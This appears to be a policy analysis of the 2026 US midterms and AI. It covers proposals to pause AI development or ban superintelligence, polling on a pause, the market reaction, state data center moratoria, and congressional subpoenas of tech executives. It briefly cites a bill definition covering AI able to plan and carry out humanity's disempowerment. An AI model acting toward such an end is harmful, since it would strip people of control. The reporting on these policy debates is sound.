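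El-Sayed first called for a pause after winning the nomination, so the call can't have helped him in the primary. In the general election his opponent, Mike Rogers, also wanted to halt data center construction, so they differed more on AI itself. El-Sayed accused Rogers of dismissing concerns about AI as "fearmongering" while holding up to $2.6 million in companies that could profit from the boom. El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate can call for a pause and still win in Michigan, at least in a very good year for Democrats, but it is much harder to tell whether the call gained him any votes.

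### Other proposals for a pause or a ban

El-Sayed built his plan on a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on September 3. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It sets a lower threshold than El-Sayed's "outthinks" because it includes systems that only match humans, and a regulator might decide that some current models already meet it.

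An earlier public statement, from October 2025, called for a ban that could eventually be lifted. More than 700 people, including Nobel laureates, signed it, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*.

| Proposal | What would pause | When the pause could end | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed, October 2026 | Training and release of the most powerful systems, and new AI data centers | When rules and enforcement exist and independent scientists certify safety | Permanent |
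| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Advanced AI development | When a new federal regulator has set rules and a review process | Permanent |
| Public statement, October 2025 | Nothing | Does not apply | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

El-Sayed will have an ally in Elissa Slotkin, Michigan's other senator, who called on December 6 for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reported that she also wants a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946.

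William Lawrence, the Democratic House nominee in Michigan's 7th district, wanted to pause both AI models and data centers, which went further than the data center moratorium that Micah Lasher supported in Manhattan.

Bills with Republican sponsors are milder than the pause El-Sayed called for. Rep. Ted Lieu's office described two of them. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to manage and report catastrophic risks under one national standard. El-Sayed cited the other, the AI Kill Switch Act, as support for part of his plan. Neither bill would stop companies from training new models.

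### Krueger's case that voters want a pause

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks the election gave Congress a reason to act on such proposals. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risks. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself and that the new Congress should produce an immediate, indefinite and international one. He expects members to argue more about how to pause AI than whether to, and quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day one".

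The headline makes a stronger claim than the article. Krueger wrote that voters "weren't only objecting to higher power bills and new server farms", which implies that those objections also mattered. His view is therefore closer than it seems to Mansoor's, which was that hatred of data centers was the main lesson of the election.

Much of Krueger's evidence is about data centers. He cites Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas, the local ballot measures, and the reelection of Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, who had publicly supported a data center moratorium. Ayotte's win contrasts with the losses of other Republicans who turned against data centers. But someone who uses a chatbot every day could have voted for any of these candidates or measures, and more voters in TrueDot's survey were mainly worried about electricity bills than were mainly worried about harms from AI.

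Krueger's better evidence is polling on AI itself. He says surveys from September and October found that Americans across the political spectrum favored a pause. He adds that most, including 70 percent of Democrats, supported American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts.

### Polls on a pause or a ban

Support for a pause ranges from 30 to 68 percent in the polls below, depending mainly on the alternatives that pollsters offered.

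Verasight asked about the idea in 2025, before it became part of the midterm campaign (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*). In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, and Common Dreams published the results. The third poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was university-sponsored and came out on September 30.

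| Pollster | What people could choose | Result | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Favor or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% favor, 16% oppose | 17% |
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | About 7% |
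| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Part of the remaining 23% |

The first two polls had no option for people who would prefer AI companies to slow down. For them, supporting the pause is closer to their view than opposing it. If the two September samples are roughly comparable, at least 38 of the 68 percentage points of support for the Sanders and Casar proposal came from people who would choose something milder than a stop if they could.

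Other details of the wording may have raised support. Verasight introduced the pause as something that "some experts have proposed". Data for Progress combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so people who wanted only one of them had to accept or reject both. Still, 63 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats supported the combination.

Poll results seem to have depended less on the sponsor than on the answers offered. Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), from a group that campaigns for a ban, put support for an immediate pause at just under two-thirds, slightly below Verasight's figure. According to the full title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans "want to slow development but not stop it", which matches Quinnipiac's finding. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports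 an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

Krueger could reasonably answer that people need to accept a law but it doesn't have to be their first choice. A pause does well by that standard. His claim that Americans favor a pause is sound if he means that most would support one when asked, but most do not prefer a pause to slower development.

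His claim about the midterms has less support, because people can favor a pause without basing their vote on it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27 percent thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) calculated that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. Concern may have grown after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, but almost nobody in Cygnal's post-election survey named AI as the reason for their vote.

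### Objections and replies

Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. El-Sayed replies that competition with China doesn't justify building something that people can't control. In June he proposed a treaty limiting the computing power used for AI, with authority to pause dangerous development. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as saying that they would support slowing down if other countries did. A law that bound only American companies would not meet that condition.

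Some supporters of a unilateral pause answer that the United States is ahead, so China would need time to catch up. *Stop AI Now*, a forum post in favor of halting AI, makes this argument but treats the speed of China's progress as an open question. The argument is stronger for a six-month pause than for El-Sayed's, which could last for years. Slotkin's proposal to stop chip sales might give the United States more time.

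Voters seem less worried about China than Trump is. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But pollsters did not ask whether American companies should stop while Chinese ones continued, which is the harder choice.

Another objection is that a government could agree to a pause and keep training models in secret. Krueger and 26 other researchers propose addressing this by changing which chips are made. The chips used to train a model, by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, can also run the finished model. Under their "hardwired" pause, factories would stop making chips that can train AI and switch to ones that can only run approved models. Someone who stole or smuggled the new chips could not use them to build a more capable model.

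Existing chips are the weak point. Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of them. If there were 20 million (an invented number), up to 20,000 could be missing, enough for a substantial training run if one government held them all. They would still provide far less computing power than the leading companies have, so a secret project would probably progress more slowly.

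MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026), from a research institute that considers extinction a serious risk, recommends building the means to halt AI before countries agree that a halt is necessary. Countries could then test the monitoring before their security depended on it. El-Sayed's inspections and shutdown drills would provide some of that testing inside the United States, though they could not show what China was doing.

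A pause would also delay the benefits of better AI. According to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), opponents of strict rules point to faster drug discovery and to small businesses that can now do work once reserved for large firms. El-Sayed himself has said AI could help with cancer and climate change. Krueger's plan would keep approved models running, so people would lose only the improvements that new models would have brought. The size of that loss depends on how long the pause lasts, which is another reason the difference between El-Sayed's two conditions matters.

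### What one senator can do

When El-Sayed takes office in January, he can introduce his plan as a bill, offer it as an amendment to other bills, and question officials in his committees. Ordering a company to stop training a model, or creating an agency with that power, would take an act of Congress, which needs support from other members and, in practice, probably Trump's signature.

A single senator has more power to delay, because the Senate handles much of its business by unanimous consent and one objection can force its leaders to spend days on a routine matter. Tommy Tuberville of Alabama held up hundreds of military promotions this way for most of 2023. El-Sayed could similarly slow a bill to override state AI laws or a nominee to the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports. The tactic has been less effective against lower-level nominees since 2025, when Republicans changed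 the rules to let the majority confirm many of them as a group. Delay would also do little to bring about a pause, because companies can keep training models while Congress does nothing.

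## How markets and lawmakers responded

Investors reacted to the election within days. On Thursday, November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 3.4 percent. All three had their worst day since April 2025, Mollman (2026) reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*.

### Share prices after the vote

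On Wednesday, when investors already knew that Democrats had won, the Dow rose 3 percent, its best performance after a midterm in 44 years. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, linked the rise to a drop of more than 8 percent in oil prices and to hopes that divided government would mean steadier policy. The market fell on Thursday, and Trump wrote that it had crashed "because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday", which doesn't explain why it rose on Wednesday.

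| Date | S&P 500 at close | Change since Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| November 3 | About 7,570 | |
| November 4 | 7,689 | +1.6% |
| November 5 | 7,354 | −2.8% |
| November 6 | 7,377 | −2.5% |
| November 11 | About 7,620 | +0.7% |
| December 1 | 7,404 | −2.2% |
| December 4 | 7,292 | −3.6% |

The figures for November 3 and 11 are estimates based on reported percentage changes. By November 11 the index had regained nearly all of the previous week's losses, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026), and stood slightly higher than on Election Day. It fell again later in the month, and on December 4 it closed below its level on the day of the rout, as technology shares lost 3.8 percent (24/7 Wall St., *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally*, 2026).

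Companies that supply data centers lost the most. The chip makers AMD and Micron each fell about 17 percent on Thursday, November 5, though AMD gained 11 percent on Friday. Nvidia lost 3.2 percent on Wednesday and 9.3 percent on Thursday, then regained 2.8 percent on Friday, leaving it almost 10 percent below its Election Day price. Troise noted in *How the Midterms Shook Up Wall Street* that Amazon and other companies that pay for data centers did better. This pattern is consistent with a fear of slower construction, which would reduce suppliers' sales but at least save their customers money.

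### What the fall shows

The best evidence that the election mattered is that two stocks tied to power and data centers fell on Wednesday while the market as a whole rose. Vistra, which owns power plants in Texas, fell 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment for data centers, fell 13 percent.

Thursday's much larger fall is harder to attribute. The chip companies Qualcomm and Arm lost about 11 percent after weak technology earnings, and South Korea's main index had dropped 5.3 percent before New York opened. *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026), an AP report in AsiaOne, added two older worries, that borrowing had become too expensive for companies to keep building and that AI shares were in a bubble. Interest rates were probably not the immediate trigger, because the yield on 10-year government bonds fell that week and was 4.84 percent on Thursday,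 down from a peak above 5.30 percent in October. The other worries may explain why bad political news caused such a large drop.

By December, still more factors could explain stock prices. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) cited an expected interest-rate increase and anger in Congress at Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The December prices are therefore poor evidence of any lasting effect of the election.

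Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so the fall on November 5 suggests that many investors thought limits on data centers had become more likely, or would be stricter, than they had assumed. They could be wrong. Dan Ives, an analyst who has long recommended technology shares, told Newsweek that investors were behaving as if the Democratic win would end AI construction, "and it will not!" The fall also isn't independent evidence that data centers helped Democrats, because investors had read the same election coverage as everyone else.

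Comparing companies would be more informative than looking at the indexes. Wells Fargo estimated that Texas has 27 percent of the data center capacity planned in the United States, and Morgan Stanley listed the developers most exposed to the state, including MARA Holdings, Cipher Digital and Galaxy Digital. If their shares fell further than those of similar companies with sites elsewhere, the Texas governor's race would be a likely reason. All three also have cryptocurrency businesses, so the comparison would need to allow for changes in the price of bitcoin.

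### Effects on construction

As of early December, no developer appears to have publicly blamed the state or national results for its decision to cancel or move a project. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said on November 6 that it would keep expanding and listen to communities. Mollman noted that the group did not say in its statement whether any company was reconsidering its plans. The obstacles companies have named come from the local measures, such as the one in Trenton, Ohio, that blocked an annexation for Amazon.

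Some companies are still planning to build in Texas. On December 1, shares in Bloom Energy rose more than 18 percent on reports that SpaceX would use its fuel cells to power a data center there, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). But only a month had passed since the election, and companies have reason to wait for the new laws before deciding whether to abandon a site. Politico expected the election to make building more expensive and perhaps push the largest companies toward states with fewer restrictions, but not to stop construction, according to Mathis's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

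### Texas

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa will inherit a pause on data centers that her Republican opponent, Greg Abbott, began. Abbott called for tighter regulation in June. Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, described this as striking in a state proud of its friendliness to business. In July Hinojosa demanded a halt to new approvals. By August 5 Abbott had begun his own moratorium, and critics wanted him to call a special legislative session to pass data center laws (KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026)). In September he told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits to data center projects until the companies had completed audits of their effects on the grid and water supplies.

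The two pauses differ mainly in how they end. Companies can end Abbott's by completing the audits, while Hinojosa wants hers to last until the legislature passes new protections. Bickerton (2026) listed her conditions in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. Developers would have to hire union labor, stop using nondisclosure agreements and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. They would lose all subsidies, and any of their water contracts that threatened a community's supply would become unenforceable.

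*Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that the length of her pause will depend on the legislative session that begins in January. The session lasts at most 140 days and the next regular one is not until 2029, so the pause could last a long time if lawmakers refuse to pass her conditions. That gives the industry a reason to accept some of her conditions. However, she does not fully control permits. The environmental agency's three commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, so she will start with Abbott's appointees, and a developer could sue if the commissioners refused to rule on a complete application.

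Ending the tax breaks may be easier, because some Republicans want that too. On November 10 Joan Huffman, a Republican Texas state senator, filed a bill to repeal tax exemptions for data centers, according to KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026). Cobler and Mahajan (2026) found in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that the sales-tax exemption costs the state more than $1 billion a year and will soon be the most expensive of its kind in the country.

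Local governments have more to lose if companies go elsewhere. On December 1, *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026) described a study that estimated data centers would bring them $5.1 billion a year by 2028, even after tax breaks that saved companies billions more. Economists told Cobler that the money could pay for services or reduce homeowners' property taxes. Repealing the state exemption would not directly reduce that revenue, but the revenue would fall if enough developers chose another state.

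### Ohio and Georgia

Amy Acton in Ohio and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia also promised to restrict data centers. They take office in January with different powers.

Acton can decide whether to keep the pause on new tax exemptions that Governor Mike DeWine began in May. She will also appoint members of the state's utilities commission as their terms expire. The commission could, without a new law, extend its rule for data centers in AEP Ohio's territory to other utilities.

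Bottoms cannot change Georgia Power's rates, which an elected commission sets, but she has more influence over taxes. In 2024 the legislature voted to suspend the sales-tax exemption for new data centers, and the Republican governor, Brian Kemp, vetoed the bill. Bottoms could sign a similar bill if legislators passed one.

### The failed Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress came close to passing a data center bill before the election. Senator Jon Husted introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act on July 16. It would have created a federal standard under which large electricity users, including data centers with peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, pay the full cost of the power plants and lines built to serve them (Jones (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*).

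The standard would not have been binding, because the bill amended a 1978 law under which state regulators must consider federal standards but can decline to adopt them. KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* described it as requiring regulators to consider whether large users should pay, and Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) called it voluntary. It would have added little in states that already made data centers pay, and states that preferred to attract data centers could have rejected it after a hearing.

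The House passed the bill almost unanimously in mid-September. Husted then tried to pass it quickly in the Senate, but it stalled there on September 17 (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). On September 30, a Senate vote to advance the bill failed with 57 in favor and 43 against, three short of the 60 needed. Only four Democrats voted in favor (Boudreaux, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*, 2026), which means that all 53 Republicans did too.

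Senate Democrats argued that the bill did not go far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*) and that it was little more than political messaging (National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026)). The bill's standard was voluntary, which supports the first complaint. But House Democrats had accepted the same text two weeks earlier, and Senate Democrats also had an electoral reason to block it, since passage would have given Husted an answer to Brown's ads five weeks before the election.

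The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3. A Democratic version could make the standard binding, but some members of both parties may resist taking a decision about household electricity rates away from the states.

### Preemption before and after January

Republicans have until January 3 to override state AI laws while they still control both chambers. To reach 60 votes in the Senate, they would need at least seven Democrats, three more than supported the much milder ratepayer bill. Attaching preemption to a bill Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill, would make it harder to reject. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders looked for a way to revive preemption in November 2025, but they left it out of that year's defense bill. Democrats have even less reason to agree now, because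 in a few weeks they will decide which bills reach a vote.

A compromise would most likely start from a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. It would override state AI laws for three years and write some existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The time limit makes the draft less threatening to states than permanent preemption, but states could not enforce the overridden laws for three years, and the technology may change a great deal in that time.

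Since his executive order of December 2025, Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed each attempt. It contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reported on November 29. But agencies can sometimes override state law where Congress has given them the authority, so the dispute would depend on whether an existing statute covers AI.

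In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the new Congress could still produce a federal standard. Democrats would probably demand strong safety rules in return for any preemption, nearly the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted when it began spending.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, gives the administration an alternative to legislation. Reuters reported on December 3 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

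These dates are voluntary commitments, so a company that missed them would not be breaking a safety law. Companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so early audits may have little to measure against. Both deadlines will have passed within a month of the new Congress taking office. If the companies meet them, Trump can argue that a law is unnecessary, and if they don't, Democrats can argue that voluntary commitments have failed.

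### How many votes a bill needs

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by extending debate. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Democrats will have too few senators to end a filibuster on their own, and too few members in either chamber to override a veto.

| Step | Votes needed if all members vote | Democrats | Republicans needed |
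|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

The veto is the larger obstacle. Democrats could abolish the filibuster by majority vote, but they would still need a quarter of the Republican senators to override a veto. Trump would almost certainly veto a moratorium, since he wrote on November 6 that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argued that the threat of a veto should steer Congress toward light regulation. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published the article, favors light regulation regardless of the veto.

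Democrats could also add conditions to spending bills. Trump would then have to accept the conditions or veto money that his own administration needs. But a funding dispute could shut down part of the government, and voters might blame Democrats.

### Measures that could pass, and Democratic divisions

A bill to protect households from data center costs has the best chance of becoming law. Nearly the whole House and every Republican senator supported a weak version in September, and Trump has said that technology companies must pay their own way. A binding version would lose some of those Republicans, but it needs only four Republican votes in the Senate if Trump would sign it. A bill requiring the outside audits in the White House accord might also attract Republicans, because Trump would find it awkward to veto a requirement he had asked companies to meet.

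A national moratorium is much further from passing. Josh Hawley of Missouri endorsed one on November 11, becoming the highest-ranking Republican to do so. Even if every Democrat agreed with him, supporters would need three Republicans besides him to end a filibuster and ten to override a veto.

Not all Democrats agree with him. Bernie Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed want to stop construction nationally, while Hinojosa would let it resume on her conditions. Other Democrats want the investment, particularly if it brings union construction jobs. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, for example, has welcomed developers. A union-labor requirement could bring the last two groups together, but it would not address objections to data centers' noise or water use, and it would probably lose Republican votes.

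Democrats are also divided on AI rules. Trahan was willing to suspend state laws for three years, while others in the party want to protect those laws from any federal override. A bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democratic senator who opposes it. If six Democrats voted against a moratorium, its supporters would need 10 Republicans to end a filibuster and 17 to override a veto.

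## Subpoenas of technology executives by the new Congress

Trump can veto a bill but not a congressional subpoena. From January 3, Democrats will chair every committee and be able to order executives to testify or hand over documents. By late November they had announced investigations involving two technology executives close to Trump, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Predictions that they will also summon others, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, are less well supported.

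### Nvidia

The most definite plans concern Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Members of both parties want to know whether it complied with export controls, the rules on which foreign customers may buy its advanced chips. On November 23 Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive, and its board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". Hakeem Jeffries, who will become speaker of the House, responded the same day by promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects his statement and those of other lawmakers.

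Elizabeth Warren, the likely chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said Huang and the board "still owe Congress answers". Another Democratic senator, Andy Kim, wants Huang to testify under oath, along with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, objected to Trump's role and said no president who had invested in a company should be involved in its board's decisions.

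This inquiry already had Republican support. Three House committees with Republican chairs had scheduled an interview with Huang for December 1 and one with Nvidia's general counsel for the next day. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said of Lutnick and Bessent that "they knowingly allowed this to happen". The change of control matters more for questions about the administration's role. Lutnick, for example, was no longer on the witness list for a Senate Banking hearing planned for December 3, but Warren could call him herself in January.

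### Musk and other possible targets

Garcia said on November 8 that he would investigate Musk's part in the firing of federal workers by DOGE, the cost-cutting group Musk led. Garcia told CNN that there was "a lot of interest, not just from our committee" in speaking to Musk, according to *Democrats plan probes of Musk, Miller, corporate America after midterm rout* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. He did not announce a subpoena or a date.

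*Corporate America's Trump trap* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article from the week before the election, describes other questions about Musk. Investigators want to know whether his companies gained contracts or favorable regulatory decisions while he worked in the White House. They also have questions about DOGE's access to sensitive government systems. Democrats have demanded records of his communications with Trump and Vladimir Putin, after he restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

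On television, Warren told companies that had cheated families and investors to "get ready for some investigations, serious ones", but named none. *U.S. attorney targets another Democrat over congressional investigations* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reported that Warren, Senator Elissa Slotkin and other lawmakers had also written to technology chief executives to ask how far Republican tax breaks had subsidized their AI investments. Those letters are a likely starting point for an investigation of data center deals. Members of both chambers are also examining whether data center projects shift the cost of power plants and lines to other customers, according to *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

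Democrats are also looking into donations to the ballroom that Trump is building at the White House. Private donors have committed at least $333 million, including $25 million each from Apple and Nvidia, and some kept their gifts secret. Warren, Garcia and Senator Richard Blumenthal have opened an inquiry into Meredith O'Rourke, the Trump fundraiser who coordinated contributions, and so far appear to be pursuing the donors through her.

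Garcia's first formal step was to send letters on November 18 telling people close to Trump to preserve their documents. There were 12 recipients, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump*. Allen (2026), in *House Dems prepare for broad Trump family probe*, named ten of them, none of whom runs a technology company. The ten include Vice President JD Vance, Trump's two eldest sons and his son-in-law, Jared Kushner.

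Basu expected Zuckerberg to face scrutiny for pressing Trump to back off AI safety regulation. He also pointed to Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, who helped his son gain control of CBS and CNN. But Basu quoted no member of Congress promising to call either man to testify. Lobbying a president against regulation is legal, so an inquiry into Zuckerberg would probably have to look for something that Meta gave or received in return.

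Party leaders may also limit the number of investigations. The day after the election, Jeffries said that Americans "clearly don't want us to try and get even" and stressed the cost of living. But seven in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll thought Congress was doing too little to check presidential power (Walker, 2026, *Democrats vow Trump investigations, but voters have another priority too*).

### How a committee issues a subpoena

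In January the new House elects a speaker and adopts its rules, the parties assign members to committees, and each committee meets to adopt its own rules. This usually takes a few weeks.

House committees have generally let the chair issue subpoenas alone in recent years, so Garcia probably won't need a vote. Most Senate committees require the consent of the other party's senior member or a majority vote. Warren could win such a vote with Democrats alone, but holding it would give Republicans notice and a chance to object.

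A new House majority can subpoena technology executives within weeks. The House previously changed hands in January 2023, when Republicans took control. On February 15, Jim Jordan, the chair of the Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed the chief executives of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft for documents showing whether the Biden administration had pressed them to remove posts.

After a subpoena is issued, the committee and the company usually negotiate over which documents the company must search for, how soon it will deliver them, and whether an executive will testify in public. Jordan's talks with Meta lasted five months. In July 2023 he scheduled a committee vote on holding Zuckerberg in contempt, then called it off when Meta handed over more documents. Sometimes the threat of a subpoena is enough to secure testimony. In October 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee voted unanimously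 to authorize subpoenas for Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Twitter's Jack Dorsey. All three agreed to testify and did so within the month.

### Contempt and enforcement

If a witness keeps refusing, the committee can recommend a contempt citation to the full chamber. The House approves one by simple majority, and Democrats will have about 40 votes to spare. Each available method of enforcing the citation has a serious weakness.

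Contempt of Congress is a crime that carries up to a year in jail, but only the Justice Department can prosecute it. The US attorney in Washington has a legal "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, though the department has long maintained that it can decline. In 2022 Biden's Justice Department declined to prosecute Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, after a Democratic House held him in contempt. Trump's department is even less likely to prosecute his allies. Attorney General Todd Blanche, once Trump's personal lawyer, told members of the administration in November, "you have a lawyer. It's me."

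An executive who relied on that protection would be taking a risk, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. Someone who defied a subpoena in March 2027 could face prosecution until March 2032, more than three years into the next presidency. Trump could remove that risk with a pardon. Asked on a podcast whether he would pardon staff and others around him, he said, "I would if I needed to. Sure" (Berkowitz (2026), in *Trump vows to protect Musk, floats pre-emptive staff pardons*). A pardon would not cancel the subpoena or block civil suits or state charges. It could also weaken a witness's right to stay silent, since that right depends on a risk of prosecution.

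Congress can instead ask a judge to order the witness to comply, and the judge can fine or jail a witness who disobeys. A 1978 law lets the Senate sue a private person, such as a chief executive, for this purpose. But senators can filibuster the resolution authorizing the suit, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. They would find those votes much more easily for a suit against Nvidia, which several Republicans have already criticized, than for one against Musk, the Republican Party's largest donor. The House can authorize a suit by simple majority, but the 1978 law doesn't cover it, and the courts have not settled whether it can sue without such a law.

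### Earlier cases

| Witness or records | Subpoena | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Ferrer, chief executive of Backpage | October 2015 | Documents, after a court order in August 2016 | About a year |
| Donald McGahn, former White House counsel | April 2019 | Testimony in June 2021, after a settlement | Just over 2 years |
| Trump's financial records at Mazars | April 2019 | Some records, after a settlement in September 2022 | Almost 3½ years |
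| Steve Bannon, former Trump strategist | September 2021 | No testimony; prison from July 2024 | Almost 3 years |

Bannon's case shows how little a criminal prosecution can help a committee, even when the Justice Department cooperates. He refused to testify to the House committee investigating the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. The House held him in contempt within a month, a grand jury indicted him three weeks later, and a jury convicted him in July 2022. He stayed free during his appeal and began his four-month sentence 18 months after the committee had closed without obtaining his testimony. His prosecution may have persuaded other witnesses to cooperate, but that is hard to measure.

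Ferrer is a closer parallel because he ran a private technology company, Backpage, a classified advertising site that senators suspected of helping sex traffickers. After Ferrer defied a subpoena, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene for him. The subpoenaed documents helped show that the company had edited ads in ways that concealed the sale of children for sex. In 2018 Congress made it easier to sue such sites. The Senate could act quickly partly because no senator wanted to defend Backpage.

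Democrats are sure of their House majority for only two years. If a dispute began in February 2027 and lasted as long as McGahn's, it would end in March 2029, after the next election. House subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress, and a Republican majority could choose not to renew them, so a witness who expects that has a strong reason to delay.

### Legislative purpose and executive privilege

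A committee also needs a legislative purpose. The Supreme Court has long held that Congress may seek information on subjects it could legislate about, but may not investigate merely to punish or expose someone.

In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the court applied this principle to subpoenas that House committees had sent to Trump's accounting firm, Mazars, and to two banks for his personal financial records. It rejected both Trump's argument that the committees had to show a special need for the records and the House's view that any plausible link to legislation was enough. Judges must ask whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how well Congress has explained its purpose, and how much the request would burden the president. The court sent the case back to the lower courts, which is one reason the case took so long.

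Those four questions apply to a president's personal papers. Huang could not ordinarily use them to protect Nvidia's sales records, but Trump might raise them if a committee asked a company about payments to his family businesses.

Under the ordinary rule, investigations of export controls and electricity costs are easy to defend, since Congress has recently considered bills on both. Investigating campaign donations is riskier. Musk could argue that a committee was violating the First Amendment by punishing him for supporting Republicans. Democrats would have a better case if they asked whether donors received contracts and tied the question to a bill on government purchasing.

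Some Democrats have made that argument easier for their opponents. After the election, Garcia told Trump's allies to "LAWYER UP". *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump* (Skinner, 2026) reports that White House counsel Will Scharf cited the remark in a November 9 letter warning against "unlawful process motivated by animus". The Supreme Court held in 1959 that hostile motives do not invalidate an investigation with a proper legislative purpose, so the remark is probably more useful to Republicans politically than in court.

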